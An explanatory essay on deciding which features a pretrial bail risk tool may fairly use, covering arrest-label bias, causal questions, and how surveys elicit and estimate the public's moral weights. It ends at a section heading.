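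Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a rule for models in which the feature enters linearly. Researchers should leave the feature out if, among people who are alike on the model's other features, it correlates in opposite directions with the recorded outcome (such as arrests) and the true outcome (such as offending). Data can settle how the feature relates to arrests, but its relation to offending usually rests on assumptions. They applied the rule to 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, simulating future crimes because nobody had observed them. Adding location improved the predictions of crime under some assumptions and worsened them under others.

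Health care data allowed a more direct check of the idea because they included later illness as well as cost. Some programmes choose patients by predicted cost, although the aim is to find the sickest. A model with 128 predictors found more high-need patients than one with 150, however many places the programme had. The extra predictors, which included past spending, had helped the larger model find expensive patients.

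Some researchers try to avoid label bias by looking only at violent crime, where police have less discretion over arrests. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach with police reports from 16 states. Arrests followed 73% of murders by white offenders and 67% of those by black offenders, but only 36% and 19% of robberies. The lower arrest rates for black offenders were largely due to differences between places. For example, police made an arrest in 54% of simple assaults in the Nashville area and 26% in Memphis. Earlier research found that minorities faced a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, so no single correction would work for all crimes.

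Missed hearings are a better target than new arrests. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, recommends trusting studies of outcomes like these more, because they depend less on police resources. Courts record missed hearings directly, although the record may not show whether a defendant fled or missed the bus. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) suggests checking whether a conclusion holds for several stand-in outcomes. If knowing whether a defendant's friends have been arrested improves predictions of new arrests but not of missed hearings, policing may partly explain the difference.

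Coston devised a test of whether a score predicts its intended outcome better than something it should not predict, and applied it to COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Given one person with a new arrest and one without, the score ranked the first higher about 70% of the time. It did almost as well at picking out people under 25 (69%) and black defendants (68%). The test could not establish that COMPAS predicted new arrests better than it predicted youth or race, though it came very close for race. Coston treats this result as inconclusive, since failing the test does not prove that a score measures the wrong thing.

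### Whether the feature causes the outcome

A feature can predict an outcome well without causing it. Suppose that 30% of defendants miss a hearing in a district with heavy policing and few buses, and 10% do elsewhere, whether or not their friends have been arrested. If 70% of defendants with arrested friends live in that district, and 30% of other defendants do, then 24% of those with arrested friends miss a hearing overall, compared with 16% of the others. Friends' arrests then help predict missed hearings but have no effect on whether anyone comes to court.

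Researchers draw such explanations as *causal graphs*, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. In this example, arrows run from the district to both friends' arrests and missed hearings. Someone who accepts the graph will compare defendants within each district and find that friends' arrests have no effect on missed hearings.

Observational data often cannot show which causal graph is right. If a difference remained within districts, it could be because friends encourage each other to skip court, or because people who skip court choose similar friends. Adjusting for more variables can also create a misleading association. In the policing example, where people lived had no effect on crime, yet among people with the same number of past arrests, those from the heavily policed area committed less crime.

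*Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (Galhotra and Sattigeri, 2020) offers a method for selecting features without a causal graph in advance, by testing which variables are statistically independent of one another once others are held fixed. Such tests can rule out some graphs, but different graphs often imply the same pattern of independence, and a common cause missing from the data can make the results misleading.

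Experiments are more convincing where they are possible. A city could offer housing or jobs to randomly chosen defendants and see whether they missed fewer hearings. This would help settle the question for "stability of employment and living situation", one of the ten features in the bail survey. A similar experiment could not test the effect of having friends who have been arrested, because researchers cannot randomly assign defendants their friends.

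Researchers must also decide how large an effect has to be to count. The survey asked whether a feature "can cause" a defendant to breach bail, and almost any feature could cause someone to. An average effect is easier to estimate, but it could be near zero for a feature that makes some people more likely to breach bail and others less likely.

### Whether group membership causes the feature

Researchers disagree about whether race can be a cause. As *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) explains, one school holds that only things someone could in principle change have well-defined effects, which excludes race and gender. Another, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, accepts causes that no one could physically change, provided that researchers specify the causal model well. In 2011 Greiner and Rubin proposed avoiding the problem by studying the perception of race, for example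 by putting different names on otherwise identical résumés.

Their approach works when someone is making a decision about a person. It could show whether police are quicker to arrest people they see as black for the same conduct, which is one way race could affect how many of a defendant's friends have been arrested. It would not detect other ways, such as the effect of past discrimination on where families live.

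Researchers also disagree about what to hold equal. Sen and Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks", made up of traits such as neighbourhood and social status, and suggest studying one at a time. Kohler-Hausmann objects that if these traits are part of what race is, a comparison that holds them equal removes much of what it was supposed to study. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), she also worries that changing one trait could change how race itself works, in which case no fixed causal graph would describe it.

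Leavitt (2026) argues in *Which Effect of Race?* that both kinds of comparison measure genuine causal effects. His example is a prosecutor deciding whether to charge someone. Researchers could compare the prosecutor's response to a black and a white suspect both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely black part of Brooklyn. Or they could compare a black suspect from Brownsville with a white suspect from the wealthy Upper East Side, because those are more typical cases. A single randomised experiment can estimate both effects. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on election campaigns and found that Hispanic voters showed no preference for a Hispanic candidate if the candidates' other traits were equal, but did prefer one if those traits varied as they typically do between groups.

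The same choice arises for friends' arrests. Suppose 60% of defendants in one racial group and 40% in another have arrested friends, but the gap is only 8 points among people from similar neighbourhoods. Even if researchers had ruled out every other explanation, they would still have to decide whether race accounts for 20 points or 8. That depends on whether they see living in a poorer neighbourhood as part of what it means to belong to that group in that society. The survey statement also covered gender, age, religion, national origin and disability, so one number would have to summarise several relationships.

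### Disparity in outcomes

To measure disparity, researchers can train the predictor with and without the feature and compare its errors. The *false positive rate* is the share of people who would keep to their bail conditions but whom the tool flags as risky. The *false negative rate* is the share of people who would breach them but whom the tool misses. Adding friends' arrests might have these effects:

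| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives without the feature | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| False positives with it | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| False negatives without the feature | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| False negatives with it | 28% | 34% | 6 points |

The feature increases the disparity in false positives and reduces the disparity in false negatives. Group A is no worse off on either measure, since the gap in false positives grew only because the tool improved for group B. Someone who cares about equality between groups may count the wider gap as a disparity, while someone who cares about harm to group A may not. The survey statement referred to "negative effects" on protected groups, which fits the concern about harm better, but the doctrine of disparate impact is about differences between groups.

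People may also care about why error rates differ between groups. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, recruited largely through university and data science networks, about a hypothetical tool for detecting cancer. Respondents were more willing to accept different accuracy for two racial groups if they thought cancer was harder to detect in one group, and less willing if they blamed unbalanced data. If the public judges bail tools in the same way, researchers will need to establish what causes the gap as well as measure error rates.

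Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2023), in *A Statistical Approach to Detect Sensitive Features in a Group Fairness Setting*, propose a quicker check that does not require training a predictor. They measure how strongly each feature depends statistically on the outcome and flag a candidate such as race or gender if its score is at or above the median for all features. They found that several features usually treated as sensitive did not necessarily lead to disparities. Their cut-off is convenient but arbitrary, because adding unrelated features can move a candidate across the median.

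### Vicious cycles

A vicious cycle takes years to develop, so a single year of court data cannot reveal it. Suppose that the share of people in a neighbourhood who have arrested friends changes like this:

next year's share = 10% + *k* × this year's share

The number *k* measures how strongly the problem reinforces itself, for instance because detained people lose their jobs and some later turn to crime. Over time the share settles at 10% / (1 − *k*). If using friends' arrests in bail decisions raises *k* from 0.5 to 0.6, the long-run share rises from 20% to 25%, but an increase in *k* from 0.7 to 0.8 raises it from 33% to 50%. A small error in estimating *k* can therefore change the forecast a lot.

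To estimate *k*, researchers could follow neighbourhoods for years after some courts adopt a tool and others do not. Where courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers could also compare similar defendants who faced strict and lenient judges, which would show how detention affects a person's later work and arrests. Neither approach is likely to capture the whole cycle, so researchers would have to combine the estimates in a simulation and assume that the relationships stay stable. They would also have to choose how many years to look ahead.

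### Volitionality and privacy

Data on volitionality could show how often people change a feature and what they lose by doing so. If 30% of defendants with arrested friends stopped seeing them within a year, that would prove that some people can, but it would not show whether a court may expect the other 70% to give up a friend or a brother.

The bail study uses two ideas of choice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues based the property on the principle that people should answer for the results of their own choices, but their survey asked whether a person "can change" the feature by making a choice or decision. A defendant's criminal record may result from his choices, yet he cannot change it now. It scores high on the first idea and low on the second, and no amount of data would show which idea should count.

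To assess privacy, researchers can find out how many people know a fact, whether it appears in public records and how much people mind sharing it. But whether passing it on is acceptable depends on who receives it and why, an idea the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls *contextual integrity*. A patient who tells a doctor about using heroin as a teenager expects the doctor to use the information for treatment. If the fact reaches a judge instead of another doctor, it is just as widely known, but many people would see a violation. Surveys can show what people expect, but whether courts should respect those expectations when public safety is at stake is part of the moral question the rule is supposed to answer.

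### Which properties data can settle

The eight properties fall into three groups:

| How far data can settle it | Property | What someone must still assume or choose |
|---|---|---|
| Largely | Reliability | How much consistency is enough |
| Largely | Relevance | The outcome, the other features in the model and the smallest gain that matters |
| Largely | Causes disparity in outcomes | The measure of error, and whether to count gaps or harm |
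| Only under stated assumptions | Causes the outcome | The causal graph |
| Only under stated assumptions | Causes a vicious cycle | How the cycle works, and for how long |
| Only under stated assumptions | Caused by membership of a protected group | The causal graph, and which traits belong to the group |
| Partly moral | Volitionality | What people can fairly be expected to change |
| Partly moral | Privacy | Who may use the information, and for what |

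Relevance and disparity belong in the top group only when courts record the outcome well, as they do with missed hearings. When the outcome is actual crime, both belong in the middle group because the labels are biased.

The sorting complicates the two-step proposal, because respondents in the bail survey disagreed most about the causal properties. Data can resolve those disagreements only among people who accept the same causal assumptions.

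Even a well-measured property must be converted before it can go into the rule, because the survey's moral weights apply to ratings from 1 to 7, whereas accuracy gains are measured in percentage points. If a gain of zero is rated 1 and a gain of 5 percentage points is rated 7, friends' arrests, which improve accuracy by half a point, score 1.6 for relevance. If a gain of 1 point is enough for a 7, they score 4. The invented rule subtracts the vicious-cycle score from the relevance score, so if the vicious-cycle score is 3, the feature fails on the first scale and passes on the second. Asking respondents about the measured gain itself would avoid the conversion.

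## Asking the public: whom to ask, what to ask and what to tell them

Once researchers have measured a feature's properties, they need a survey to find out how much moral weight the public gives each one. The answers should reflect what respondents value, not their guesses about how bail works. Whether they do depends on who answers, what form the questions take and what facts respondents are given.

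### Whom to ask

Many studies of algorithmic fairness rely on crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (Hannan, Chen and Joseph, 2021) surveyed 747 of them in the United States, of whom 58% leaned Democratic, 31% leaned Republican and 76% were white. The paper warns against generalising its specific results to any wider population.

A panel matched to the census gives a better estimate of what a country thinks. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021) used a panel of 1,009 people who resembled the US population in sex, age and ethnicity. Such a panel can still differ from the population in unmatched traits, such as the share of people who have spent time in jail.

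This matters for bail because the people with the most at stake are a small minority. Suppose that 5% of adults have been held in jail before a trial. A random sample of 1,000 adults would include about 50 of them. If half of them called a feature fair, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, compared with 3 for the whole sample. To learn what former detainees think, researchers have to recruit more of them and report their answers separately. They should do the same for victims of crime, whom bail decisions also affect.

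Officials are another option. Judges know how courts use a risk score, and in Denver the policy makers supplied the values. The closest evidence on how officials might answer comes from Nyarko and colleagues, who surveyed lawyers and computer scientists alongside the public. Information about the effects of using race or gender changed all three groups' answers by similar amounts. Professional knowledge may therefore make less difference than expected, although most of these professionals do not decide bail cases.

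Crowdworkers are usually good enough for testing whether wording changes the answers, because researchers can assign wordings at random and compare the groups. But a state that wants moral weights for its courts needs a matched panel and separate samples of the people most affected.

### Four kinds of question

Researchers can ask about friends' arrests in several ways:

| Format | Example | Who supplies the facts |
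|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Is it fair to use friends' arrests in bail decisions? | The respondent, silently |
| Rating with property ratings | The same question, then: how relevant are friends' arrests? | The respondent, openly |
| Conditional question | Is it fair if it makes the predictions more accurate? | The researcher supplies one fact and the respondent the rest |
| Conjoint design | Here are two invented cases with their properties. Which is fairer? | The researcher, for every property on the list |

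A direct rating shows whether people currently accept a feature, but it doesn't provide moral weights. One person may rate the feature "unfair" because of a factual belief about policing, while another may object on principle.

The 2018 bail survey collected property ratings, which reveal such differences. Researchers can then see which ratings tend to go with which verdicts, although a high relevance rating may only reflect approval.

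A conditional question changes one fact. Nyarko and colleagues report that in the 2016 survey on process fairness, 21% of 100 crowdworkers called it fair to use race to predict a defendant's risk. When they were told that race made the prediction more accurate, 42% did. For gender, the figure rose from 26% to 55%. Accuracy evidently mattered to some respondents, but the question did not specify how much it improved. One respondent might have imagined one more correct prediction per thousand and another a hundred more. The same people answered both questions, so some may have felt invited to change their minds.

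In a conjoint design, a computer combines the properties at random. Suppose a survey describes an unnamed piece of information by how much it improves predictions and by how much using it worsens the problem it measures. The shares of respondents who call it fair might be:

| Extra correct predictions per 100 defendants | Problem stays the same | Problem becomes 5 points more common |
|---|---|---|
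| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

Four extra correct predictions raise support by 30 points, or 7.5 points each. Making the problem 5 points more common lowers support by 20 points, or 4 points for each 1-point increase. One extra correct prediction therefore offsets an increase of almost 2 points in how common the problem is. This ratio is a moral weight expressed in the units that researchers measure.

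Researchers can now add the facts about a real feature. Suppose using friends' arrests raises the number of correct predictions by only 0.5 per 100 and makes the problem 5 percentage points more common. If support keeps changing at the same rates, about 26% of people would call the feature fair.

Only the conditional and conjoint formats specify any of the facts instead of leaving respondents to judge them. In the conjoint survey, a person who distrusts the police is as likely as anyone else to see the version with five extra correct predictions, so her beliefs about accuracy cannot distort the weight given to accuracy, as long as she accepts what she reads.

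A respondent will guess at anything the survey leaves out. If the description does not cover privacy, she may assume that accurate information is usually private, and part of her objection to using private information will then look like a low weight for accuracy. Naming the feature invites more such guesses, but if it is unnamed, respondents cannot notice a moral objection that the researchers forgot to list. Researchers could name the feature for half the sample and compare the results.

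Even a clear explanation may not prevent misunderstanding. For *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 500 US adults which biases in AI programs most deserved a review. The programs played people from different groups, and the instructions explained that any differences came from these simulations. Participants still often treated the differences as traits of real groups and judged whether they were plausible. For example, programs playing women were more likely to set off a siren on meeting a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look too fearful, while another thought it realistic.

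### How much the setting and the wording matter

Hannan and colleagues used a conjoint design to test how much answers depend on how researchers ask. Each respondent saw ten pairs of invented people and chose which one in each pair should get or lose a service. A computer randomly set each invented person's race, age, criminal history, health, occupation, children, upbringing and politics.

It also gave each respondent one of 16 versions of the task. The setting was social work or Covid care, and the stakes were high (housing or a life-saving treatment) or low (college tuition or pain relief). Some respondents had to give the service to one person, while others had to take it away. Some had to choose the fairest outcome, while others answered a question that did not mention fairness.

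The effect of age depended heavily on the service. Respondents chose 70-year-olds for tuition help in only about 40% of comparisons, when 50% would mean that age did not matter. They also disfavoured 70-year-olds for life-saving treatment but favoured them for housing and pain relief. They treated other traits more consistently, favouring people with children and disfavouring people with a history of violent crime in all four settings.

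The wording mattered less. Hannan and colleagues tested the two changes of wording in each of the four settings and found a statistically significant effect in three of the eight tests, all with low stakes. Only one of the three, the effect of giving or taking away tuition help, would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests. The tests found no significant effect for housing or life-saving treatment, but the settings averaged fewer than 200 respondents each, so the tests could have missed a modest effect.

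The researchers then asked respondents how important each trait had been to them. The answers matched respondents' choices fairly well, except on health. Respondents reported relying heavily on health, especially when allocating life-saving treatment, but their choices showed little sign of it. Asking people directly for their moral weights may therefore produce weights that they do not apply.

Choices have their own limits as evidence. Respondents mostly ignored race when it was listed, but they penalised criminal records, which are more common in some racial groups partly because of how the police and courts work. The experiment cannot show whether respondents would have defended the resulting racial disparity if they had seen it. It also varied the traits of people, not the properties of features, so it shows which information respondents used but not why they thought it fair to use. The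 two-step proposal needs a conjoint survey that varies those properties.

### What happens when respondents learn the facts

Nyarko and colleagues asked people to choose between a risk tool that considered a defendant's race and one that did not. Without further information, 90% preferred the race-blind tool. When the question was about gender, 65% preferred the gender-blind one. Many respondents gave moral reasons and said that using race was simply wrong.

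Other respondents first read a short argument for using race: police often arrest black men for minor violations but let white men go, so a race-blind tool will overestimate the risk that black defendants pose. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the race-blind tool) to +3 (strongly prefer the tool that uses race), their average answer was close to zero.

A third group saw invented figures. The race-blind tool always released half of black defendants and half of white defendants, while the race-specific tool released between 30% and 70% of black defendants. Support for using race rose with the number of black defendants released. Respondents who learned that the race-specific tool would release fewer black defendants answered almost the same way as those who had no information. Nyarko and colleagues concluded that people generally expect the use of race to put more black defendants in jail.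 Asking people whether a tool should use race, without telling them the effects, therefore measures this expectation along with any moral objection.

The written argument had a larger effect than any of the figures. Nyarko and colleagues suspect that its examples were easier to relate to. But the text also included a description of the race-blind tool as discriminatory and a statement that some experts wanted to include race. Respondents may have been reacting to the facts, the experts or the moral language, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. Plain figures are safer for estimating moral weights, even if they have less effect on people's answers. They should also cover public safety, which the researchers left out to keep the task simple.

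Other kinds of information have no visible effect. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* gave some of its 1,193 participants two paragraphs explaining that employers or courts had long treated certain groups unfairly. These participants rated the algorithms, including those that favoured the disadvantaged groups, much as everyone else did. This may be because the paragraphs described past injustice in general, whereas Nyarko and colleagues described what a particular tool would do to defendants.

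The paragraphs also did not name the groups. When the researchers asked participants which groups they considered marginalised, 82% mentioned racial minorities, 23% mentioned women or men, and 16% mentioned people with low incomes. So participants who rated the same description may have had different beneficiaries in mind.

Tong and colleagues tested a harder kind of fact. If a disease is more common in one group than another, a model's accuracy will usually differ between the groups even if its developers did nothing wrong. This is part of the problem of *infra-marginality*. The researchers thought that figures on how common cancer was would confuse people, so they showed them how accurate a model was when trained on each group alone, for example 88% for one race and 78% for the other. Respondents then rated the fairness of three models for both groups together:

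| Model | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal, at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Unequal, as before | 88% | 78% |

Respondents preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, respondents gave the unequal model the highest average rating. Its lead over the model at the average accuracy was clear, but its lead over the one at the higher accuracy was less certain.

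This result is strange because moving from the unequal model to 88% for everyone would help one race and harm nobody. Tong and colleagues think respondents treated the original accuracies as a baseline. Respondents may also have doubted that a model could reach 88% for both groups, in which case their factual beliefs affected their answers even though the survey had stated the facts. Most had some technical background, which would make such doubts more likely.

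### Letting people design the test

Some researchers let members of the public make choices that engineers usually make. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) invited 30 people without AI expertise to assess a model that rated loan applicants' credit as good or bad. In individual sessions of nearly two hours, participants chose which of 20 features to check for unfair results, picked a measure of fairness for each, and set how much unfairness they would tolerate.

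Experts who work with the same data often check only age, gender and whether someone is a foreign worker. The 26 participants whose answers were analysed checked six features on average, and 15 of them included whether the applicant had a telephone. Most used different fairness measures for different features. The most common choice was *counterfactual fairness*, which requires a person's result to stay the same if only one feature changes.

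The participants were also strict when they applied counterfactual fairness to age, tolerating an average deviation of 6%, whereas developers commonly allow differences of about 10% between groups. But the question did not mention any downside of being strict, so the answers do not show how much accuracy the participants would have given up for fairness, which is what a moral weight has to express.

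Luo and colleagues left out four participants who had judged which features the model should use instead of whether its results were fair. That made sense in a study of outcome fairness, but for the two-step proposal those four were answering the right question, and a survey about outcomes would have missed their views.

None of the 26 chose *demographic parity*, the rule that each group should receive favourable results at the same rate. Yet *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019) found that demographic parity best explained the choices of 80% of participants in a crime prediction task and 73% in a cancer prediction task. That study inferred each person's rule from a series of choices, while Luo and colleagues explained the rules and let people pick. The studies also differed in subject and sample, so the format may not be the only reason for the conflicting results.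 An inferred rule is also only the best fit among the rules tested. When the researchers removed demographic parity from the list, they could not confidently match most participants with any rule.

### Whether people give the same answer twice

During a single session, 10 of Luo and colleagues' 26 participants changed their minds about which features mattered most. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, followed people for longer. They asked 30 people, and then 82 others, which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. They repeated the same pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing the order of the patients and their traits. On controversial pairs, people departed from their own usual answer 10% to 18% of the time. On uncontroversial pairs in the larger study, they did so at most 1% of the time.

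*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found that, among 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated question departed from the person's more frequent answer 6% to 20% of the time. Someone who flipped a coin for each of ten showings would do so about 38% of the time, so 20% is about half the rate that guessing would produce.

The problem is worse for moral weights than for verdicts. People answer easy cases consistently, but their answers reveal little about the weights, because almost any sensible weights lead to the same choice. Researchers learn most from hard cases, where a feature scores well on one property and badly on another, but people waver on these cases.

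Keswani and colleagues also fitted a formula to each person's answers in each session. The longer the gap between two sessions, the more a person's formulas differed. Some people had started to consider fewer of the patients' traits, while others seemed to vary at random.

Random slips tend to cancel out in a large sample, so the average weights may be much steadier than any one person's. Boerstler and colleagues measured only individuals, so they could not test this. But when people change their minds after reflection, the later answer is better evidence of what they think. Researchers cannot tell from the choices alone whether someone slipped or reconsidered, so they could repeat a few hard questions a week later and ask anyone who gives a different answer to explain it.

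Researchers should be careful about excluding people who waver. Of the 380 people who began Tong and colleagues' survey, 186 did not finish. The team removed another 109, some for finishing too quickly and others for giving different answers to repeated questions. These checks remove careless respondents, but they can also remove people who find the question difficult. Researchers should report the weights with and without the respondents they removed.

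### Whether people should see each other's answers

People will change a moral judgment without hearing an argument. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave 2,159 people real dilemmas from Reddit about matters such as money, family and work. Participants gave a verdict and said how confident they were. Some then saw what share of Reddit users agreed with them, and everyone answered again.

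When people saw how opinion was divided, 15.9% of their judgments weakened, meaning that they changed their verdict or became less confident. In the control group, which saw nothing about others' views, the figure was 5.3%. The information also made many people more confident. Of the judgments with room for more confidence, 25.9% strengthened, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

A survey that shows running results would measure both what respondents think and how they react to early answers. Researchers should therefore collect private answers first. If they want respondents to discuss the question, they can hold the discussion afterwards and record the answers again, so that a reviewer can see how much the discussion changed them.

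### Signs of a bad survey

A reviewer can detect many of these problems from the questionnaire and the data:

| Warning sign | What to check |
|---|---|
| The report gives only the final sample size | How many people began, why the researchers excluded anyone, and whether the weights change if they are put back |
| The questions use words such as "relevant" or "harmful" without figures | Whether two readers would name the same measurement for each word |
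| Respondents had to guess an important fact | Whether the researchers asked pilot respondents what they had assumed |
| The background text argues for one answer | Whether people on both sides of the issue accept it as accurate and complete |
| Nobody tested whether respondents understood the facts | Whether the survey asked them to repeat a key figure, and how many got it right |
| Two properties always appear together | Whether the cases include accurate features that cause harm and inaccurate ones that do not |
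| Everyone saw the same wording in the same order | Whether the weights differ between randomly assigned versions |
| Respondents answered each question once | How many changed their answers to hard cases when they saw them again |

Researchers can fix a sample with too few Republicans or former detainees by recruiting more of them or giving their answers more weight. But if the questions left out a fact, researchers have to run the survey again, because they have no record of what each respondent assumed.

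## Estimating the moral weights from the answers

The 2018 bail survey shows how researchers can derive moral weights from survey answers. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues estimated how much each of the eight properties counted in people's verdicts on ten COMPAS features by examining how those verdicts varied with people's ratings of the properties.

### How the survey worked

The researchers ran their surveys online in September and October 2017. Respondents read that judges in Broward County, Florida, had started using a computer program to help them decide which defendants to release before trial, and that the program took a certain feature into account. They then read an example from the COMPAS questionnaire, which for "personality" was whether the defendant could "sweet talk" people into giving him what he wanted. Before launching the surveys, the researchers had five people think aloud while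 answering, and revised the wording until no new problems came up.

Two pilots came first. In one, people judged whether each feature was fair to use and picked their reasons from a list of the eight properties, with a box for anything else. They cited relevance in 74% of answers, and cited reliability and causing the outcome in more than 40% each. In the other pilot, people rated the properties and saw no question about fairness.

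In the main survey, each respondent answered the fairness question and the property questions for all ten features, on scales from 1 to 7. The fairness question came randomly before or after the property questions. The respondents were 196 crowdworkers and 380 members of a commercial panel that roughly matched the US population in gender, education and politics. Among the crowdworkers, 57% were liberal and 17% conservative, compared with 37% and 24% of the panel. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues mainly report the crowdworkers' answers, which they considered higher in quality. The panel's answers followed similar trends but showed less agreement.

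### Where respondents agreed

These are the crowdworkers' verdicts. "Fair" means a rating from 5 to 7, "neutral" a 4, and "unfair" a rating from 1 to 3.

| Feature | Fair | Neutral | Unfair | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Defendant's own criminal history | 94% | 3% | 3% | 0.75 |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 7% | 24% | 0.28 |
| Stability of employment and living situation | 62% | 9% | 29% | 0.20 |
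| Personality | 46% | 10% | 44% | 0.14 |
| Criminal attitudes | 40% | 9% | 51% | 0.15 |
| Neighbourhood safety | 30% | 7% | 64% | 0.25 |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 7% | 67% | 0.27 |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 7% | 70% | 0.29 |
| Education and school behaviour | 21% | 8% | 71% | 0.29 |

Most respondents rejected five of the ten features, although none of the five is a trait like race or gender that anti-discrimination law protects.

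The *consensus score* in the last column is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if the answers are spread evenly. It comes from Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of answers is:

consensus = 1 − H / ln(*n*), where H = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + … + sₙ ln sₙ)

Here *n* is the number of possible answers and each *s* is the share of people who gave a particular answer. For personality, the shares are 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44, so H is 0.95 and the score is 1 − 0.95/1.10 = 0.14.

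The score can be low even when most people agree. Two-thirds of respondents opposed using the criminal history of family and friends, but the score for that question is only 0.27. The score also doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. On a seven-point scale, a group split evenly between 6 and 7 scores 0.64, the same as a group split evenly between 1 and 7.

Respondents also disagreed about the properties. The consensus score was above 0.5 for at least some features on relevance, reliability and privacy, but below 0.5 for every feature on volitionality and the four properties that involve cause and effect. It was lowest, under 0.2, for the two properties about discrimination. One would expect this pattern if people were guessing, since few of them have any evidence about what causes a defendant to breach bail.

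### Turning ratings into weights

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked whether a single rule could predict everyone's verdicts from their property ratings. If people reasoned in very different ways, no single rule should work well for most of them.

They used *logistic regression*, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no answer. They counted ratings from 4 to 7 as "fair" and ratings from 1 to 3 as "unfair". The method adds up the weighted property ratings and converts the total into a probability:

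score = a + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₈p₈

probability of "fair" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88%, and a score of −2 gives 12%. The computer searches for the weights that make people's actual answers most probable. If people who rate a feature as relevant usually call it fair, relevance gets a large positive weight. The researchers added a standard penalty for large weights, which makes the method less likely to fit quirks of the sample. They fitted the weights to a random half of the answers, tested them on the other half, and repeated this five times.

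The rule correctly predicted 88% of the crowdworkers' verdicts and 87% of the panel's. Always answering "fair" would have been right for about 57% of the crowdworkers' verdicts (1,125 of 1,960). Giving the majority verdict on each feature, a tougher standard, would have been right for about 72%. The rule does 16 points better than that, so people's own property ratings explain a good deal of why they depart from the majority.

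It was also at least 80% accurate for more than 85% of the individual crowdworkers. It erred mainly on mild verdicts, misclassifying 33% of the answers at 4 and 36% of those at 3, compared with 1% of those at 7 and 6% of those at 1. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, since people waver on close cases.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then applied the rule to each respondent's property ratings and compared the resulting predictions. When respondents disagreed about a feature, the predictions did too. The rule was the same for everyone, so the predictions differed only because the ratings did. The researchers concluded that much of the disagreement about fairness comes from how people assess the properties rather than how they weigh them.

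### The size of the weights

The weights are easier to read as *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If a property has an odds ratio of 2, each extra point on its scale doubles the odds that a respondent calls the feature fair, with the other ratings unchanged. The weight in the formula is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio.

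Grgić-Hlača and colleagues estimated these figures in a further regression on both samples combined. The regression allowed for differences in overall leniency between individuals and between the two samples. Panel members had 1.54 times the crowdworkers' odds of calling a feature fair. The last column below is calculated from the odds ratios and shows how much the odds change when a rating rises from 1 to 7.

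| Property | Odds ratio per point | Weight | Odds multiplied by, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2.47 | +0.90 | 227 |
| Causes the outcome | 1.29 | +0.25 | 4.6 |
| Reliability | 1.27 | +0.24 | 4.2 |
| Volitionality | 1.18 | +0.17 | 2.7 |
| Causes a vicious cycle | 0.84 | −0.17 | 0.35 |
| Privacy | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.74 |
| Causes disparity in outcomes | 0.95 (not significant) | −0.05 | 0.74 |
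| Caused by membership of a protected group | 1.03 (not significant) | +0.03 | 1.2 |

Relevance has by far the largest weight. One extra point of relevance offsets about five extra points on the vicious cycle scale and outweighs a move across the entire privacy scale. A court that adopted these weights would mainly consider whether a feature is relevant.

People may still care about discrimination, despite the results in the last two rows. Privacy and disparity have the same odds ratio, 0.95, and privacy only just reached significance (p = 0.049). The confidence interval for disparity runs from 0.89 to 1.02. At the lower end, moving from 1 to 7 would halve the odds of a "fair" verdict, and at the upper end it would raise them slightly. Respondents also agreed least about which features cause discrimination. If many of them were guessing, their ratings would be noisy, which tends to make a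 weight look smaller than it is.

The researchers themselves offered the figures as an illustration of the method. They did not expect the same odds ratios in other settings.

### Two people who disagree about one feature

Suppose that Anna and Ben are equally lenient and judge the same feature. Anna rates it three points higher than Ben on relevance and three points higher on causing the outcome. They agree on everything else. According to the odds ratios, Anna's odds of calling the feature fair are

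2.47³ × 1.29³ ≈ 15.1 × 2.15 ≈ 32

times Ben's. If Ben's probability is 20%, his odds are 0.25. Anna's are then about 8, which is a probability of 89%. The two of them will probably give opposite verdicts even though they use the same weights.

Now suppose data settle both properties, putting relevance two points above Ben's rating and causing the outcome one point above it. The rule then uses the same values for both people, so the gap between them closes. Ben's odds rise by a factor of 2.47² × 1.29, or about 7.9, and the probability for both is 66%. The two-step proposal is meant to resolve disagreements in this way.

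It assumes that Anna and Ben have the same weights and that their property ratings are the reasons for their verdicts. The survey supports each assumption less strongly than the 88% suggests.

### Why one accurate rule is weak evidence of shared weights

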